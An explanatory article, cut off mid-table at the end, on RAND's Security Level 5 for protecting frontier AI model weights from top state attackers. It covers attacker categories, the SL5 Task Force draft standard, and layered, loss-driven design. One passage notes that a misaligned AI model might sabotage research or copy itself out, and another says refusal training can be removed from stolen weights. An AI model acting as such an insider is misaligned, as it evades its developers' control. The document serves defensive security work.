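# Security Level 5: defending frontier AI datacenters against the most capable attackers

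## What does Security Level 5 mean?

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels of protection for advanced AI models. The RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization, defined the levels in 2024 and matched each one to a kind of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop an amateur who spends a few days on the attack. SL5 is meant to protect against one of the world's most capable states when it has made a particular AI model one of its few top-priority targets. RAND judged at the time that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit cross-industry group, has been working out since March 2025 what AI companies would have to build to reach it, and published a first draft of a standard in March 2026.

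### Models, weights and datacenters

A language model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of numbers, and its architecture, which is a recipe for calculating with them. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, fill terabytes of storage. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through layers of weights to predict the next token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of a word. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Running a finished model this way is called inference.

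Training sets the values of the weights. The developer starts with roughly random numbers, has the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights, so anyone who has a copy of them can remove it with more training.

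Both jobs run in AI datacenters. The chips that do the arithmetic are called accelerators, and the best-known type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Each accelerator works under a host, an ordinary computer that loads programs and feeds in data. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers spread it over many, connected by fast links called interconnects. The machines sit in racks, and the datacenter also contains storage systems, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. Defenders have to protect the weights in several of these places: in storage, in transit between machines, and in the memory of the accelerators, where they normally have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them. Weights may also be kept outside the datacenter. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in the talk *Security* that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers'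 own hardware, including laptops.

Customers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally have no access to the weights. They send text to an application programming interface (API), which passes it to the model and returns the model's answers. Since every request goes through the API, the company can watch for misuse, block it and ban the people responsible.

### Why RAND chose to protect the weights

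*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) deliberately covers only one of an AI company's many secrets, the weights of its frontier models, and how to keep outsiders from stealing, copying or mimicking them. Part of the reason is that stealing a frontier model costs less than building one. Reproducing a model takes chips, training data and the know-how its developers have accumulated. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the report's first author, added that a thief would probably save a lot more in practice, because these figures leave out talent and infrastructure.

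Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

Theft also ends the developer's control over a model. Developers of open-weight models already give up that control by publishing the weights for anyone to download. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted that people who run such models on their own or rented computers are harder to monitor than people who go through an API. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards "effectively meaningless"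 once users have the weights. A stolen closed model would be in the same position, except that only the thief would have the copy. The developer also could not take that copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024.

RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and it is small enough for one of them to memorize. Training data often come from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the company never had exclusive control of them. Weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or prevent. Many people use a model, but few need to read its weights directly, so a company can put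 a narrow, copy-resistant interface between the users and the weights. RAND excluded open-weight models because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. It then defined a security level to match each category. The table summarizes the definitions, as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

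| Level and attacker | People | Time and budget for the operation | Starting position | What a system at this level does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1, against OC1: amateurs | One person with some limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | "Can likely thwart" amateur attempts |
| SL2, against OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | "Can likely thwart most" such efforts |
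| SL3, against OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; an insider has significant access | "Can likely thwart" syndicates or insiders |
| SL4, against OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people experienced in various relevant professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | "Can likely thwart most" such operations |
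| SL5, against OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations |

In RAND's definition, the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation include hackers and specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations. They have the help of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The budget is for a single target. For comparison, RAND noted that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to all its cyber operations in 2020. RAND defines an OC5 operation as one "roughly less capable than or comparable to" this description, so the figures are upper limits, and RAND's scale has no category for anything much bigger.

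The categories rank operations, not countries or groups. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations reach OC5. The same intelligence agency can therefore be an OC4 attacker for one company and an OC5 attacker for another, depending on how much it wants what the company has. SL4 is the level for defending against routine state espionage, but a developer needs SL5 if it expects its model to be among the most sought-after targets in the world.

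To work out defenses against each category of attacker, RAND drew on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members of frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. Experts then helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each category of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. Feasibility varied widely between attackers. For example, according to the press release for the report (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance.

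RAND used the ratings to place each defense at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs to defend against them if it aims for SL5 but not if it worries only about criminals. RAND then adjusted the lists of defenses over several rounds with the experts, because defenses interact and any one of them may fail. The levels are based on structured expert judgment, not tests on working systems, and the experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two.

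### Reading the definition of SL5

Most of the wording in RAND's definition of SL5 is familiar from the lower levels, and the differences are informative.

The definition applies to a "system", so a company can hold one model at SL5 and run its payroll at SL2, as long as attackers can't reach the model through the payroll computers.

RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker, meaning that the defense will probably work. For SL5, it wrote that the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the attacker. This requires only that a well-informed person could reasonably make the claim, even if other well-informed people disagree.

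Given RAND's scope, "thwart" means keeping the attacker from getting the weights. An attacker who reads the company's email for a year but never gets the weights has been thwarted in this sense.

The word "most" in the definition of SL5 also appears at SL2 and SL4, but it matters more at SL5 because a single successful operation is enough to lose the model for good. RAND put no figure on "most", but suppose, for illustration, that a system has an 80 percent chance of stopping each top-priority operation and faces five independent operations. The chance that it stops all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A system could therefore meet the definition of SL5 and still, more likely than not, eventually lose its weights.

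RAND's formal definition of SL5 is hedged with "plausibly" and "most", but other descriptions tend to drop one or both words. RAND's own introduction to the levels describes an SL5 system simply as "protected from" top-priority operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps "plausibly" but omits "most". The SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, omits both and describes security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors". RAND's formal definition is the weakest of the four, and it is the one to keep in mind when a company announces that it has reached SL5.

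### Levels, benchmarks and standards

A security level is defined by which attackers a system can stop, whatever methods the defender uses. For each level, RAND also published a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum needed to reach that level. The SL5 benchmark includes everything from the four lower levels and adds, among other things, a completely isolated network for storing weights, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information, and eight independent layers of security.

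RAND called these lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company might reach a level with different measures. It might also carry out every listed measure and still miss the level, because it did so badly or because an attacker found a route the list doesn't cover. RAND also warned that several of the SL5 measures did not yet exist in usable form, though it tried to leave out anything that would need novel research.

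A standard is even more specific than a benchmark. It consists of controls, which are individual requirements precise enough for an engineer to implement and an auditor to check. For example, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for protecting weights against criminals and insiders. They address 31 kinds of attack, and a company should be able to implement them in six to 12 months.

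For SL5, the corresponding document is the task force's draft. Like RAND's SL3 controls, it builds on Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that high-security organizations commonly use. Many entries in the catalog have blanks for each organization to fill in. The draft is an overlay, meaning it keeps NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. For example, supervised access is a short list item in RAND's benchmark. A NIST control restricts who may walk around a facility without an escort and lets each organization specify who qualifies. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the blank with staff who hold the highest of five internal clearance tiers. They add that two authorized people must be present at all times, and that everyone else, including vendors, must be escorted continuously and have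 their activities logged.

### The SL5 Task Force

The task force has worked within the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, under Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Thiergart said it had around 40 people in May 2025. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and datacenter operators. A separate track of industry security leaders advised on direction. The draft's acknowledgments include the chief information security officer of OpenAI, the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that this does not imply their endorsement. MATS, an AI research program in which Thiergart is a mentor, now describes the effort as an AI security lab with Thiergart as chief executive,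 and says the team is building prototypes of mock SL5 datacenters with frontier companies.

The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to (its web page gives three to six months). A company could then keep working at a lower level of security, which is faster and more convenient, until it judged that a model needed more.

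Such a switch works only if the slow parts are ready beforehand. A company can change its access rules in six months, but it cannot put up a shielded building in that time, and chip designers need years to add a security feature to an accelerator. Version 0.1 of the standard therefore covers only what companies must plan years ahead: facilities, hardware, and the organization needed to vet and monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security government baselines. Later versions are to map these out.

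### Protection of what, and from what?

RAND's SL5 concerns the theft of model weights. RAND acknowledges that research secrets, a model's integrity (that nobody has tampered with it) and its availability (that it keeps running) also matter, but sets them aside. The task force's draft aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a longer list of assets. The list starts with covered models, the draft's term for models that a company has designated as needing SL5. It also includes research and software that would help a rival develop something comparable, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs from which an attacker could reconstruct a model's abilities.

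RAND considered five settings, including models that serve the public through an API and models that run on a customer's premises. The draft standard has a wider scope because it mainly addresses an AI company that is close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They argue that at such a company, the best models are increasingly valuable for doing research inside the company, and less for answering customers.

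Thiergart argued in 2025 that sabotage matters more once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Each advance may then speed up the next, so even a short interruption could make the leader lose its position permanently. A covert attack that slightly degrades the models' performance might do the same more slowly. A rival that has already caught up would have little reason to steal weights, but it could still use sabotage to get ahead. The argument depends on how fast automated research would compound, and Thiergart conceded that nobody knows whether the victim would have days, weeks or months to recover. RAND's case for guarding weights doesn't depend on such a forecast, because models have already leaked and a stolen model is useful immediately.

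Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. RAND focused on weights because they are bulky and few people need to read them. A valuable research idea can be, in Thiergart's words, "just a couple lines of code", and the researchers who use it have to know it. The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend (a misaligned model) might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for this threat, although many defenses against spies would also restrict a model.

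RAND researchers have since widened their use of the term. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 sites that only run finished models, and covers algorithms and the data users send in as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a separate five-level scale for protecting research know-how against the same five attackers. They say a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. So a claim to have reached "SL5" is incomplete unless the company says what it is protecting and against which kind of harm.

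## Why is perfect security treated as out of reach?

RAND takes it as given that "no system is ever completely secure", and hedged its definition of SL5 accordingly. It never sets out the reasons as a single argument, but its evidence fits one with four premises:

1. The most capable states have methods of attack that defenders don't know about.
2. An attacker needs only one path to the weights, while the defender has to close all of them.
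3. A useful system needs people, inputs, outputs, repairs and suppliers, and each of these is a possible way in.
4. Passing a test doesn't show that no path exists.

If all four hold, a company can never be sure that a working system will keep out a top-priority state operation, however much it spends, though the operation may still fail.

### Attacks that defenders don't know about

The best-documented gap between attackers and defenders concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed. In a 2017 study that RAND cites, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found that an exploit developer who discovers a zero-day has a median of five years before an outsider discovers it too. Google's public list of zero-days used by attackers has grown by about 30 a year since 2014, and it includes only those that someone detected.

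A zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. States can also collect them by law. China, for example, requires people who find a flaw to tell the government before they tell the company responsible. RAND counts a large, steady supply of zero-days as a separate kind of attack, because a defense that works against an attacker with two zero-days may be useless against an attacker with 50.

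States have also known about whole methods of attack long before the public did. In the late 1980s, researchers published a code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis, which could undermine most ciphers of the time. IBM had discovered it as early as 1974, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it.

Outsiders can't tell how far ahead the top states are now. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If that is even roughly true, anyone who judges the danger by publicly known attacks will underestimate it.

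In Operation Triangulation, one attack that was discovered, the attackers used four zero-days to spy on employees of the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky through their iPhones. The phones were infected even though Kaspersky's business is detecting malware.

### One path against 38 kinds of attack

The 38 ways of getting at model weights that RAND identified, which it calls attack vectors, fall into nine categories.

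| Category | Number of vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Known flaws that nobody has patched, zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking employees, guessing passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weak encryption, hidden backdoors |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Misconfigured servers, forgotten copies of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software, imitating a model by querying it |
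| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching disconnected networks, side channels (unintended leaks such as radio emissions), wiretaps |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planted USB devices, armed break-ins, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment, software or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack vectors against real systems. Experts rated the feasibility of each vector from 1, meaning a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, to 5, meaning more than 80 percent. Tricking employees scored 3 for amateurs and 5 for criminal syndicates and every more capable attacker. Planting a job candidate inside the company scored 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the two most capable attacker levels, and 1 for all others. This is one of eight vectors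 that matter only when defending against OC4 and OC5. Another is gaining leverage over the company, for example through an investment that looks innocent at first. A company that has kept criminals out for years therefore has little evidence of how it would fare against a state.

The scores assume a target with only basic security, and the experts counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The scores therefore don't measure how likely an SL5 site is to lose its weights.

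Real attacks usually combine several vectors, so "one path" means a complete chain of them, and a defender can stop the attack by breaking any link. But the attacker chooses the chain, and, as RAND points out, strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, guards and encryption around the main copy of the weights don't protect a copy that a researcher has left on a less secure server.

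If a company has a 95 percent chance of closing each of the 38 vectors, and those chances are independent, its chance of closing all of them is 0.95 to the 38th power, or about 14 percent. At 99 percent each, it is still only 68 percent. This calculation exaggerates the danger, since one open vector rarely gets an attacker all the way to the weights, but it shows why closing most of the vectors isn't enough.

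The most capable states have the money and staff to try many routes of attack. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants, according to press reports that RAND cites. In 2023 the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Even North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10 to 20 percent of its military budget.

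A state spends only a small part of such resources on any one target, but it can reuse what it has already built or bought. If it pays $2.5 million for a zero-day and uses it in 100 operations, the cost per operation is $25,000. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the cost of developing an attack from scratch. However, each operation might expose the tool and make it worthless for all the others.

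### A working system always has ways in

An air gap, meaning that the protected system has no network connection to the outside, closes most of these paths, but attackers can still get across it. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had an air gap, yet the Stuxnet malware reached the plant's control systems and damaged its centrifuges. The attackers got in by exploiting the plant's need for maintenance and equipment. According to Yahoo News reports that RAND cites, they set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant and attacked five of its vendors beforehand.

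Malware has crossed air gaps in cases other than Natanz. The security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks from a 15-year period that used USB devices to get into air-gapped networks, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Air gaps also fail without an attack. Many classified networks run automatic tests to check that they are cut off from the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

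Data and software have to come into an AI datacenter, and at least some results have to go out. Machines also break down, and an attacker might cause a breakdown in the hope that engineers under pressure will connect a diagnostic device to a system they are supposed to keep isolated. At SL5, RAND would have the engineers leave the system down instead, which is safe but could stop work for a long time.

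Suppliers and staff are harder to do without. Hackers based in China accessed tens of millions of security clearance forms held by the US Office of Personnel Management, using a login stolen from a subcontractor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every category of attacker, including amateurs. They studied research know-how, so the finding applies only partly to model weights.

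### What a passed test proves

A failed test attack doesn't prove that a system is secure, because the testers may have missed a way in. Anyone can inspect the code of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, yet people have reported 21 high-severity flaws in it over nine years. The Log4Shell flaw was in widely used logging software for close to a decade before anyone disclosed it.

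Even a perfect test record can't rule out a substantial risk of theft. Suppose a company hires ten independent teams to steal its weights and all ten fail. If each team had a 26 percent chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the company can't rule out a risk that high. This also assumes that the teams are as good as the real attackers, which is doubtful when the attackers are 1,000 people with secret methods and years to work.

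US intelligence agencies presumably have better testers than any company could hire, but they have still lost some of their most closely held secrets. In 2017, the Vault 7 leak revealed that the CIA had zero-days for the major phone and computer operating systems, along with web browsers and routers. The NSA had reportedly known for years about the Windows flaw behind its EternalBlue tool when the tool leaked. Attackers then used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND notes that Chinese hackers acquired and used another NSA exploit at least four years before its discovery.

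### AI models that find zero-days

Since 2024, AI models have become much better at finding flaws of this kind. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). According to *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, frontier AI can find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected such abilities to be broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict access, but that they cited no classified sources or methods for this forecast.

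AI mainly helps attackers by making private stocks of zero-days cheaper. A group that could once afford two might now have 50. States may also have better models than the public knows of. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China quite possibly has very good private systems.

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the first chance to find flaws because they can search their own software before deploying it. At SL5, RAND already asks for a dedicated team that looks for zero-days in anything relevant to the company's systems, and AI could make such a team far more productive. This should help most at a site that runs little software and seldom changes it, where the team might find nearly all the flaws. AI helps less with flaws in chips, which are often impossible to patch, and hardly at all with a bribed employee. The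 agencies expect AI to improve defense "over time", but say that it is already accelerating the threats.

### Why eight layers, and why independence is hard

If an unknown attack may defeat any single defense, it makes sense to put several in a row, so that the attacker has to defeat them all. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independent means that each layer should hold even if the attacker has completely defeated all the others. The company tests every layer separately and treats the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers rises with the attacker's ability to find new attacks, from two for attackers who have an occasional zero-day to eight for those who can produce zero-days and unexpected solutions at a high pace.

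Suppose that a state has a 50 percent chance of defeating each layer. If the eight layers are truly independent, its chance of defeating them all is 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.4 percent. Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that a single cause defeats all eight at once. The total becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percent

This is almost 14 times as high as before, and not much lower than the 6.3 percent that four independent layers would give. Adding eight more layers would only lower it to 5.0 percent, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.9 percent. The inputs are invented, and RAND gives no estimate of how often one cause defeats several layers. But unless that chance is tiny, a company that already has several layers should probably spend its next dollar on finding what they have in common.

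Layers of security may share administrators, chips, suppliers or a building. Experts told RAND that even when a system has several layers of access control and encryption, certain people in technical operations or the legal department may have emergency access that bypasses many of them. A shared supplier can also be a common cause of failure. Hackers who compromised SolarWinds software affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A company could buy each layer from a different supplier, but it would then have more suppliers to vet, and two of them might still use the same chip. An intelligent attacker will look for these overlaps, which makes them more dangerous than they would be if layers failed only by accident.

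### Could a sealed or proved system be perfect?

Even a sealed machine, with no cables, visitors or repairs, isn't perfectly secure if people use the model, because information has to leave the machine to answer them. A sealed machine that nobody uses might be perfectly secure, but deleting the weights would give the owner the same protection. The machine's chips and software also come from many suppliers, so it could have been compromised before it was sealed.

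Mathematical proof is a more serious candidate for perfect security. In formal verification, engineers prove that a design meets its specification for every possible input, which no amount of testing could show. RAND wants this at SL5 for the most important hardware components. But the proof applies only to the design as described. The factory may build something slightly different, or the chip may leak secrets through its power consumption, which the specification doesn't cover. The specification may also allow something its writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. A forum commenter who used to work in formal security made a similar point, that even with perfect enforcement, it isn't obvious that anyone could write a perfect security policy.

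Isolation and formal proof can still make the problem much smaller. RAND's 2026 design for sites that only run finished models combines strict partitioning, one-way data links and formal methods, and RAND considers it buildable today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, RAND had judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The design's narrower scope probably explains part of the difference, because a site that doesn't train models or support research on them needs far fewer people and connections. RAND presents the design as an SL5 facility and doesn't claim that it would be perfectly secure.

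### Are the top states unstoppable?

Some experts RAND consulted claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. One forum commenter was nearly as pessimistic. Another participant had proposed aiming for an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. The commenter thought this was an unreasonable goal for a file in use, and said that RAND had left out a range of standard spying techniques. The commenter also thought companies would never accept the necessary isolation and supply rules. In the commenter's experience, organizations that learn what real assurance would take usually refuse, then build a poor substitute and pretend it is equivalent.

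The commenter may well be right about how companies will behave. The technical claim is weaker, because most of the famous failures involved something small, such as a password or a hacking tool. A frontier model's weights are too large to fit into an email. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), drew on input from 21 security experts and calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. The people behind Stuxnet had to get a small program into Natanz, while someone stealing weights has to get a huge amount of data out of a datacenter. Experts disagree about how much limiting outgoing data would help.

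An imperfect defense can also be valuable. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model's weights each year, and better security cuts this to 20 percent. The chance that the weights are still safe after two years rises from 25 to 64 percent, and the average time until the theft rises from two years to five. Against a rival who wants to keep up with the leader, a three-year delay may be almost as good as prevention, because newer models will have overtaken the stolen one. The delay helps much less against someone who wants to misuse a dangerous ability, since the ability will be just as dangerous later.

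Even the top states run only a handful of OC5 operations, so using one to steal a model means giving up some other target. If the defenders notice the attack, the state may lose zero-days it was using elsewhere. The company also learns that it no longer has the only copy, and can warn its government.

Nevo argues that a national program would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and give the United States the option of resisting the most capable states if that became strategically important. This case holds against most of the pessimism about perfect security, because the first benefit would remain even if the second proved impossible.

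Other experts thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, including OC5. If they are right, companies could skip the completely isolated networks and much of the expense. RAND doesn't report how many people held either extreme view, or why. Its experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on break-ins, suppliers, spies and side channels. Outsiders know least about these areas, which matter most at SL4 and SL5. The measures that would most harm productivity and company culture were also among the most controversial.

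The feasibility scores can't settle the dispute because they are a rough center of opinion, most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and every score is for a target with basic security. A planted employee might have a better than 80 percent chance of helping an OC5 operation at an average technology company, but a much lower chance at a company that had carried out every SL3 measure. The optimists would need to show that stronger security also makes the other attacks that only states can carry out much less likely to succeed, including those unknown outside intelligence agencies.

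## How does SL5 become a bounded engineering problem?

SL5 becomes a bounded engineering problem when designers settle five things before they choose any equipment: what they are protecting, which losses they can't accept, which attacker they assume, how long the protection has to last, and what the site will not do. These decisions narrow the task to one engineers can take on, such as keeping one very large file from an attacker with a $1 billion budget for three years. Without such limits, they would have to design a building that keeps every secret from everyone forever, which is impossible.

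Without such limits, the task keeps growing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reports that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. It calls the wider problem "fractal" because each additional type of hardware, ownership or use has its own security consequences.

### What each limit saves

Each asset on the list brings its own requirements. Thiergart and colleagues base their rules for buildings on ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for highly classified intelligence, but a company needs only part of it. Which part depends on whether the company worries only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and AI models acting on their own. Storing weights in fewer places also shrinks the area to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About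 AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few places, such as the datacenter that trained it and perhaps a few others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) would shrink the protected area further with secure weight modules, dedicated hardware for holding weights, but warns that such hardware isn't a complete solution.

The losses the owners consider unacceptable determine how the site is allowed to fail. If theft is the only one, the site can shut down whenever something looks wrong. If interruption is also unacceptable, an attacker can do harm just by triggering a shutdown, so the designers need backups, which may mean more copies of the weights to guard.

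SL5 designers assume an attacker running an OC5 operation. RAND's description of such an operation sets upper limits on people and money, so designers can leave out measures that would matter only against a much bigger effort.

Requiring secrecy for only a limited time can save even more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, written about datacenters whose operators may themselves be hostile, argues that tolerating slow leaks makes the defenses vastly cheaper. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 560 billion bits, which would take about three and a half years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. An owner who needs only two years of secrecy could tolerate that leak and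 wouldn't have to find and block every faint signal.

This tolerance works only for big secrets. At the same speed, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second. If the attacker already had an encrypted copy of the weights, they could then decrypt it.

Giving up a function removes all the attacks that depend on it. For example, one control in NIST's catalog has a blank for how to separate the publicly accessible parts of a system from its internal networks. Thiergart and colleagues fill in "not applicable" because their SL5 Network, the disconnected network in which a company develops and uses its most sensitive models, has no publicly accessible parts.

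### Starting from losses

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, but a designer who works through a list of threats can never be sure that it is complete. Comer and Young (2026) discussed how to secure an AI datacenter against a state in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk at an MIT workshop in March 2026. They began with the site's goals and the losses its owners can't accept, and only later turned to particular defenses. A list of losses is short, and it stays the same when somebody invents a new attack.

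Their method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), comes from accident prevention. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that many modern accidents happen even though every component does what its designers specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut off the descent engines as soon as leg sensors registered a landing. The sensors also produced false signals while the legs were unfolding, so the software shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface. Thomas (2024) uses the same accident to teach the pattern STPA looks for, in which misleading feedback leads a controller to issue a command that is harmful at that moment.

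The method has four steps, illustrated here with an invented site that runs one model. A release computer decides which files may leave the site, and a human supervisor sets the computer's rules.

1. The team defines losses, hazards and constraints. A loss is the loss of anything the owners value, in this case an outsider getting the weights. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, in this case weight data crossing the site's boundary. A constraint is the hazard turned around, so weight data must not cross the boundary. A second constraint covers failure: if weight data do cross, the site must detect this and stop the flow before a usable amount has left.
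2. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The supervisor gives rules to the release computer, which opens and closes the outgoing link. Its feedback is a label on each file, such as "answer" or "weights".
3. The team asks how each command could lead to the hazard. A command can do harm if someone gives it, if someone fails to give it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Opening the link is harmful if the file contains weights. Leaving it open after an answer has gone out is harmful too.
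4. The team looks for reasons why this might happen. Suppose that the machine running the model also writes the labels. An attacker who controls that machine can label a piece of the weights "answer", and the release computer will let it out while working exactly as specified.

The team now requires that the release computer not rely on labels from a machine an attacker may control. It could instead drop files and let the site send out only short pieces of text. Either way, the team can trace its decision back to the loss it prevents, which helps when someone later wants to undo the decision.

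The analysis traced what would follow if one machine were under hostile control, regardless of which software flaw the attacker had used. The method is therefore useful against zero-days, because the team can plan for their effects without knowing about them. It also helps the designers focus on what they can influence. Leveson and Thomas point out that the engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, an AI company can control what crosses the site's boundary, though not how much a state wants its model.

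Leveson and Thomas report that in comparative evaluations, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, while taking less time and money. But they are promoting their own method, and the older methods in these comparisons were for analyzing accidents, not espionage. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that the security version of the method doesn't consider data confidentiality, which is what weight theft violates.

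The objection is only partly right. Leveson and Thomas include the loss of sensitive information among their examples of losses, so a team can start its analysis with the loss of the weights. But a diagram of commands and feedback may miss leaks that no command causes, such as radio emissions from a chip. A team working on SL5 should also trace where the data go, including by accident. It can use RAND's list of attack vectors to check for routes it has overlooked.

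### Five things a site can give up

Comer and Young laid out the steps of the datacenter's work and a generic architecture, then removed every step and feature they judged unnecessary, which they call "aggressive pruning". Next they defined how each controller had to behave, and they repeated the process as the design became more detailed. The table lists their five main decisions and the likely effects.

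| Topic | Decision | What attackers lose | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
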